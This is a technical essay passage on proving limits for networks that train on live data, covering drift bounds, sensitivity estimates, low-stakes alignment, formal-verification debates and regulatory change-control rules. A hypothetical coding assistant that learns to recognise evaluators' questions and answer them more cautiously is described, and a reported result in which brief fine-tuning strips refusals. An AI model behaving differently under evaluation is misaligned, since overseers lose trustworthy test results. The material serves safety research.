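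This protection works whatever the network learns, but it requires a trusted fallback controller and a quick way to recognise a bad command. An operator can keep a frozen copy of a recommender as a fallback, but has no quick way to detect that the model has wrongly stopped recommending a song.

### Deep networks since 2025

For a long time, most proofs allowed only a network's last layer to adapt, because its weights affect the output linearly. Newer work covers every layer by approximating the network as linear in its weights near their current values and bounding the remainder. Akbari, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov-based Adaptive Transformer (LyAT) for Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, applied this to a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. With θ for its weights, Φ′ for the slopes of its output with respect to them, and Γ for the learning rates,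 the rule is

dθ/dt = proj(Γ(Φ′ᵀe − σθ))

which combines error-driven learning with leakage towards zero and projection. The transformer had no prior training. It flew a quadrotor drone around a figure of eight for 240 seconds with a typical error of 22 centimetres.

The theorem gives a minimum probability that the output and weight errors stay within a fixed bound. The designer cannot calculate that probability, because it depends on the unknown starting error in the weights and on how closely the network can represent the unknown forces. The theorem requires a known relationship between control signals and motion, a sufficiently small starting error, and ideal weights that approximate the unknown forces well throughout a bounded region. As in the one-parameter example, leakage enlarges the error bound, here through the term ½σθ_max², where θ_max is the largest allowed size of the weights.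 The designer cannot turn leakage off, because the theorem holds only if σ exceeds a threshold. Leakage towards zero also erases responses that the recent flight path has not used.

The proof bounds the remainder by the square of the weight error, but the transformer contains max(0, z) units, whose jump in slope at zero can violate that bound. *Adaptive Control as an Information Gradient Flow* (2026) states the method only for networks that are twice continuously differentiable.

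Persistent excitation is even harder to achieve in deep networks. *System Identification and Control Using Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks without Persistent Excitation* (Hart, Patil and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network with output w₁w₀x. Doubling w₁ and halving w₀ leaves the output unchanged, so no data can determine both weights. The paper's analysis restricts the weights to a bounded set and penalizes their size strongly enough that the set contains a single best solution.

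They also keep a store of past measurements and train on it alongside new ones. Control engineers call this concurrent learning, and it amounts to replay. The inputs then need to be varied enough only for a finite time, while the store fills up, for the weights to converge to a neighbourhood of the ideal ones. In simulations, this improved the network's model of the machine by 40.5 to 73.6 per cent, and by 59 and 75 per cent in two tests on points away from the path the machine had followed. The output error hardly changed, so measuring it alone would not have shown the benefit of replay.

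Other recent results restrict the problem in different ways. *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks* (2025) adapts one selected layer after a fault and proves that the output error stays bounded if ideal weights for that layer exist. *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps* (2026) restricts each update so that the controller and machine remain stable together. *End-to-End Stability of Online Active Learning in Large-Scale Neural Systems* (2026) states a theorem for deep networks in general, but the theorem requires persistent excitation, hidden units whose output always rises or always falls with their input, and slopes that never reach zero or change sign in the operating range. Units that compute max(0, z) fail the second requirement because their output is flat for negative z.

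In the drone's controller, a separate feedback term pushes the output error towards zero in proportion to its size, and the network only has to compensate for forces that the designer could not model. The proof depends on that feedback term. A language model or recommender that trains on its users' responses has no comparable term, because its weights produce the whole output.

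## The case for and against formal proofs of slow adaptation

The F-15's engineers could not prove that their adaptive network was stable, so they limited what it could do to the aircraft. The operator of a recommender or language model can similarly try to prove a limit on how much a day of training can change the network's responses. The main alternative is to test the network, but tests have a weakness that proofs can avoid.

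### Tests that expire

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates the weakness with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known vulnerabilities, and writes secure code by default. It then keeps training on users' reactions for six months. It learns more about attacks from security researchers who discuss vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons. Users who object to a refusal usually turn out to have a good reason, so it learns to refuse less often. It may also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that evaluators ask, and answer them more cautiously than other users' questions. The original test results no longer describe the system, even though nobody has attacked it.

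The operator can repeat the tests, although CodeBot may learn to pass them without becoming safer if the test conversations enter the input stream. Keeping those conversations out of training prevents this, but each test still covers only one set of weights and a finite list of inputs. A network that updates its weights 100,000 times a day has new weights more than once a second. A theorem can cover all of those weights and every input stream in a stated class, including streams that nobody thought to test.

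Slow change also makes tests more useful. If a round of testing takes six hours, the network has made 25,000 more updates by the time the results arrive, and a lower learning rate keeps it closer to the version that was tested. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that a language model's safe behaviour tends to hold throughout a region of weight space and collapse abruptly at the edge. A single large step can cross that edge. Many small steps might stay inside, but they will cross it too if they keep going in the same direction, and because the collapse is abrupt, test scores may not fall beforehand. An operator therefore has reason to watch both the test scores and the network's distance from the tested version.

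One of the Oxford Martin proposals is a drift bound, which would require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested. Exceeding that distance would trigger a new evaluation.

### A limit on a day's training

Most large training runs already contain what the simplest drift bound needs. In gradient clipping, the program measures the length of each gradient and, if it exceeds a threshold G, shrinks the gradient to length G. Step t then moves the weights by at most ηₜG. The distance from start to finish can't exceed the sum of the steps, so

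‖w_T − w₀‖ ≤ G(η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T) = GS

Now let K be the network's sensitivity to its weights, a number such that moving the weights by a distance r changes the output for a given input by at most Kr. It follows that

change in output ≤ KGS

This bound holds for any stream, as does the earlier bound of G²S on the rise in an old loss. The earlier bound required every gradient to be short, including the gradients of old cases, but clipping shortens only the training steps. It doesn't change how sharply an old response depends on the weights, so K has to account for that separately.

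A clipping threshold of 1 is realistic. *Gradient Shaping Beyond Clipping* (2025) describes it as the common choice in large-scale training and reports that about 80 per cent of gradients are typically shorter than 1. In *OPEN-1B* (2026), a documented run on about 400 billion tokens, clipping at 1 affected 0.16 per cent of steps once training had settled. The run also skipped five steps whenever a gradient was longer than 5, which happened twice.

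With G = 1, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and 100,000 updates a day, the weights can move by at most 0.1 a day. If K is 10, no output can shift by more than 1 point in that time. A classifier whose right answer leads by more than 2 points in the morning will therefore still give that answer in the evening, whatever data it trains on during the day. If K is 10,000, the limit is 1,000 points, which is too loose to be useful.

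The figure of 0.1 assumes plain gradient descent. Momentum with β = 0.9 raises it to 1, because each gradient keeps contributing to later steps. With Adam, clipping the gradient no longer limits the step, because Adam rescales each weight's gradient to a typical size near one. A single step can then move every weight by about η. In a network with a billion weights, that step has length about 32,000η, and the daily limit becomes roughly 3,200. To get the smaller limit with Adam, an operator has to clip the step after the optimizer has computed it. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess et al., 2025) describes another option, the Muon optimizer, whose learning rate directly limits the size of its update to each weight matrix.

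The bound is also pessimistic, because it allows for every step going in the same direction. If the directions were random, a day's movement would be about 0.0003 instead of 0.1. A program can measure the actual distance directly by keeping a copy of the starting weights, though there is no such simple way to measure K. The sum GS is needed only for guarantees made in advance, such as how long training can run before the next test.

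### How sensitive real networks are

Proofs that cover all possible weights give enormous values. According to the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), if every weight lies between −B and B and every input between −1 and 1, a suitable value is

K = (2CBd)^L · n

where L is the number of hidden layers, d is the width of the widest layer (counting the input), n is the number of weights, and C limits the slope of the units. For InterContiNet's digit classifier, with B = C = 1, the formula gives about 1.2 trillion, and each further layer would multiply that by more than 1,500.

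Newhouse's team met the same difficulty with transformers. They trained language models with a guaranteed limit on how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. This limit differs from K but is closely related to it, because changing an early weight changes the input to every later layer. With the limit set at 10, a model with 145 million weights predicted 21 per cent of next tokens correctly. To match the 39.4 per cent of an ordinary model, they had to raise the limit to 10²⁶⁴. That bound is probably very loose, since the largest signal inside the model on a batch of 393,000 tokens was only 160, but computing the exact value is known to be intractable.

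Estimates at a network's current weights are far lower. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, measured a sensitivity of about 563 for ResNet18 on one photograph, where the right class led by 2.55 points. Their theorem states that no change of weights can overturn the answer unless

lead ≤ √2 · K · (distance moved)

which here means a distance of at least 0.0032. At 0.1 a day, training could cover that in 46 minutes, and a guarantee lasting a whole day would need a learning rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Nor is 563 strictly a guarantee, because the sensitivity may be higher a short distance away.

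Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, get a provable figure for a language model by changing what the operator serves. Before answering, the program adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. For any test scored between 0 and 1, the average score of this noisy model has a sensitivity of at most

K = 1/(σ√(2π))

however erratic the original network is. Averaging over the noise smooths out the sharp edges. Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, kept a score of at least 0.9 on a test of refusing harmful requests with σ = 0.003, which makes K about 133. A sharper version of the theorem guarantees a score of at least

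Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) − r/σ)

after the weights have moved by r, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That comes to 83 per cent for r = 0.001, 61 per cent for 0.003 and 50 per cent for 0.0038.

| Network | Status of the estimate | K | Training time covered, at 0.1 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | Proved for all weights between −1 and 1 | 1.2 trillion | Less than one update |
| ResNet18, one photograph | Measured at the current weights | 563 | 46 minutes |
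| Qwen2.5-7B with noise, safety score | Proved, from a measured starting score | 133 | 55 minutes, until the guaranteed score is 50 per cent |

The last row is less discouraging than it looks, because the theorem has to allow for the worst possible direction. It covers a distance of only 0.004, while noise with σ = 0.003 on seven billion weights moves them by a total distance of about 250 and does little harm. Chen, Wei and colleagues searched for the worst direction in several models and found that a very small movement along it destroyed every ability they tested. Real training falls between random noise and this worst case. Fine-tuning on data like the original left safety intact over about the same distance as random noise did. Data of a different kind shortened that distance, and ten steps on harmful examples removed the model's refusals while its scores on mathematics and coding held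 up. An operator can't assume that live training resembles random noise, particularly if some users are trying to manipulate it.

K = 10 is easy to achieve if the operator freezes everything except the final linear layer. Evans and Tanner point out that the sensitivity is then the length of the vector entering that layer. A program can rescale this vector to length 10, so the day's limit of 1 point holds for every input. As with certified regions, the proof is strong because so little of the network is learning.

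### Non-convex losses and unknown drift

The movement bound limits damage, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will learn anything. Theorems that do guarantee adaptation mostly assume convex or strongly convex losses, which neural networks don't have. Their defenders can reply that a theorem is still useful for choosing a design. For example, an engineer can use the cube-root formula to choose learning rates and batch sizes, then test them on the real network. The proof then provides hypotheses rather than a guarantee, and checking it by computer helps mainly by removing errors like those ProofLoom found in published sources.

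Drift poses a different problem because a tracking theorem needs a limit on how fast the best weights move, and nobody can promise that listeners' tastes will change by no more than a given amount next year. Violating a theorem's assumptions even slightly can lead to instability, as happened with the machine in the Rohrs counterexample from control engineering.

The usual answer is to check the assumption while the system runs and to prove the weaker statement that either the error stays within its limit or an alarm stops the training. A program can measure exactly how long each step is and how far the weights have moved from the tested ones, but it has to infer drift from noisy errors. At 100,000 examples a day, the 22,000 needed to detect slow drift in the one-weight model would take more than five hours to arrive, and by then the guarantee would no longer hold. Stopping the training can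 also be unsafe, because a frozen network can't adapt to the drift that set off the alarm.

### Averages and rare disasters

Even a perfect tracking guarantee usually covers only the average loss. If losses run from 0 to 1, a proof that the average loss will rise by at most 0.001 still permits complete failure on one case in a thousand. For a service with 400 million requests a day, like Cursor's Tab, that would be 400,000 daily failures, and they could all involve the same rare kind of request.

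Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, sets out when this is tolerable in *Low stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour counts over periods longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, k the number of decisions before retraining can respond, and T the number of decisions in total. The aim is to keep the total shortfall, compared with a system that always acts as intended, to the order of

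ρk√T

With ρ = 1, k = 100 and T = 100 million, the bound is a million in total, or 0.01 per decision (ignoring constants), and the average keeps falling as T grows. If one decision could do as much harm as a million ordinary ones, the bound rises to 10,000 per decision, which makes the guarantee worthless.

Christiano argues that when stakes are low, changes in the inputs are not a serious worry, because the system keeps training and adapts before its bad behavior does much harm. He acknowledges that the regret bound behind this argument has been proved only for convex losses. He expects something similar for neural networks because he thinks the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find, and if gradient descent gets stuck, it limits that model as well as the actual system. This argument is plausible, but he himself describes it as heuristic.

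The formula also shows a drawback of slow adaptation. A lower learning rate gives evaluators more time to check for bad behaviour, but it also prolongs that behaviour by delaying the correction of mistakes, which in Christiano's terms is like raising k. The delay is acceptable in a music recommender but not in a driving system. Christiano treats catastrophes as a separate problem, which he thinks is harder even to state.

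He adds that low stakes don't guarantee safety, because a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small changes, none of which people understand. The movement bound allows the same gradual drift if an operator measures each day's movement from the day before, since a limit of 0.1 a day permits 36.5 in a year. The limit has to apply to the distance from a fixed set of tested weights.

Proofs that hold for each individual case protect better against single disasters. The movement bound holds for any input whose K is known, and a certified region can protect a rare case that the specification names.

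### Proving that behaviour is acceptable

Nobody has a formal definition of acceptable behaviour for a chatbot. The most ambitious response is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple and colleagues, which proposes building AI systems from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification under the world model. If the system keeps training, the proof has to cover every set of weights it could reach.

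Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that formal proofs won't be available in the near term for the threats that matter most. Proofs apply to symbols, so a guarantee about the physical world is only as good as the model of it. Models of the worst threats would have to include human bodies and minds. In 2022, a leading simulation modeled one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, while a person has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Such models would also need data about their starting conditions, and after years of work researchers had mapped about a millionth of a human brain.

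His example of what verification can do is the computer that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers proved that bugs in its software would not make the software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing. Roughly half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20 per cent of the risk to software. On those figures, flawless software would cut the failure rate from 50 per cent to about 40 per cent.

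Dickson also expects AI to help with proving theorems, but not with modelling the world or writing specifications until it is too late. ProofLoom shows that the first half of that prediction has held up well. The second half matters more here, because as proofs become easier to produce, deciding what to prove becomes a larger share of the remaining work.

These objections are strongest against claims about harm in the world. In a comment published with the essay, a commenter objects that it criticizes the most ambitious version of the programme and neglects narrower examples in Dalrymple's own paper, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens, or a machine that nobody can log into without the right credentials. Most theorems about slow adaptation are narrow in this way. The claim "No response to these 500 requests will change by more than 1 point today" is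 about a program, so proving it requires no model of human biology. The proof would not show whether those 500 requests are the right ones to check. Pham and Sun's digit classifier, for example, kept every certified label but forgot whole digits.

Dickson's last objection is that a proof about a deployed product is hard to audit. A person talking to a chatbot over the internet can't confirm that the proof describes the model they are using, and continued training makes this harder because the model keeps changing. The movement bound would make auditing easier because an inspector wouldn't need a new proof for every set of weights, only evidence that the clipping code runs, that the learning rate is what the operator says it is, and that the program measures distance from the tested version. Those few hundred lines of code are about as suitable for verification as the rover's software. Even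 the sceptical speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, supports using AI to write formally verified software, while insisting that it does not replace research on AI safety.

### What approval bodies ask for

Two of the main bodies of law provide for products that change after release by having the manufacturer describe the changes in advance. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's claim that existing rules assume a clear line between development and deployment is therefore too sweeping.

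In the United States, a 2022 amendment to the law on medical devices (section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act) lets the Food and Drug Administration approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each one. In guidance finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, the agency recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The guidance covers changes that software makes automatically and changes that engineers make by hand. The testing part of the plan should include acceptance criteria, and an update that fails them should not go into use. This approach is much better suited to a network that retrains monthly and passes a test each time than to one that changes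 every second.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and medicine. A substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that a product meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, changes in a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. Article 15 also requires providers to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training. These duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months.

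Aviation authorities have been more cautious. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers networks that finish training before approval and excludes networks that learn in flight. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" from "learning" systems and gives priority to learned systems.

None of these texts requires a mathematical proof. A proof could still help a manufacturer describe changes in advance, which is the hardest requirement to meet for a network that trains on live data. The manufacturer can't specify the network's future weights, but it could commit to training only the final layer, staying within a stated distance of the approved weights, and retesting before exceeding that distance. For a medical device, it would also have to show how a change of that size could affect patients, such as how many more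 tumours the altered network could miss.
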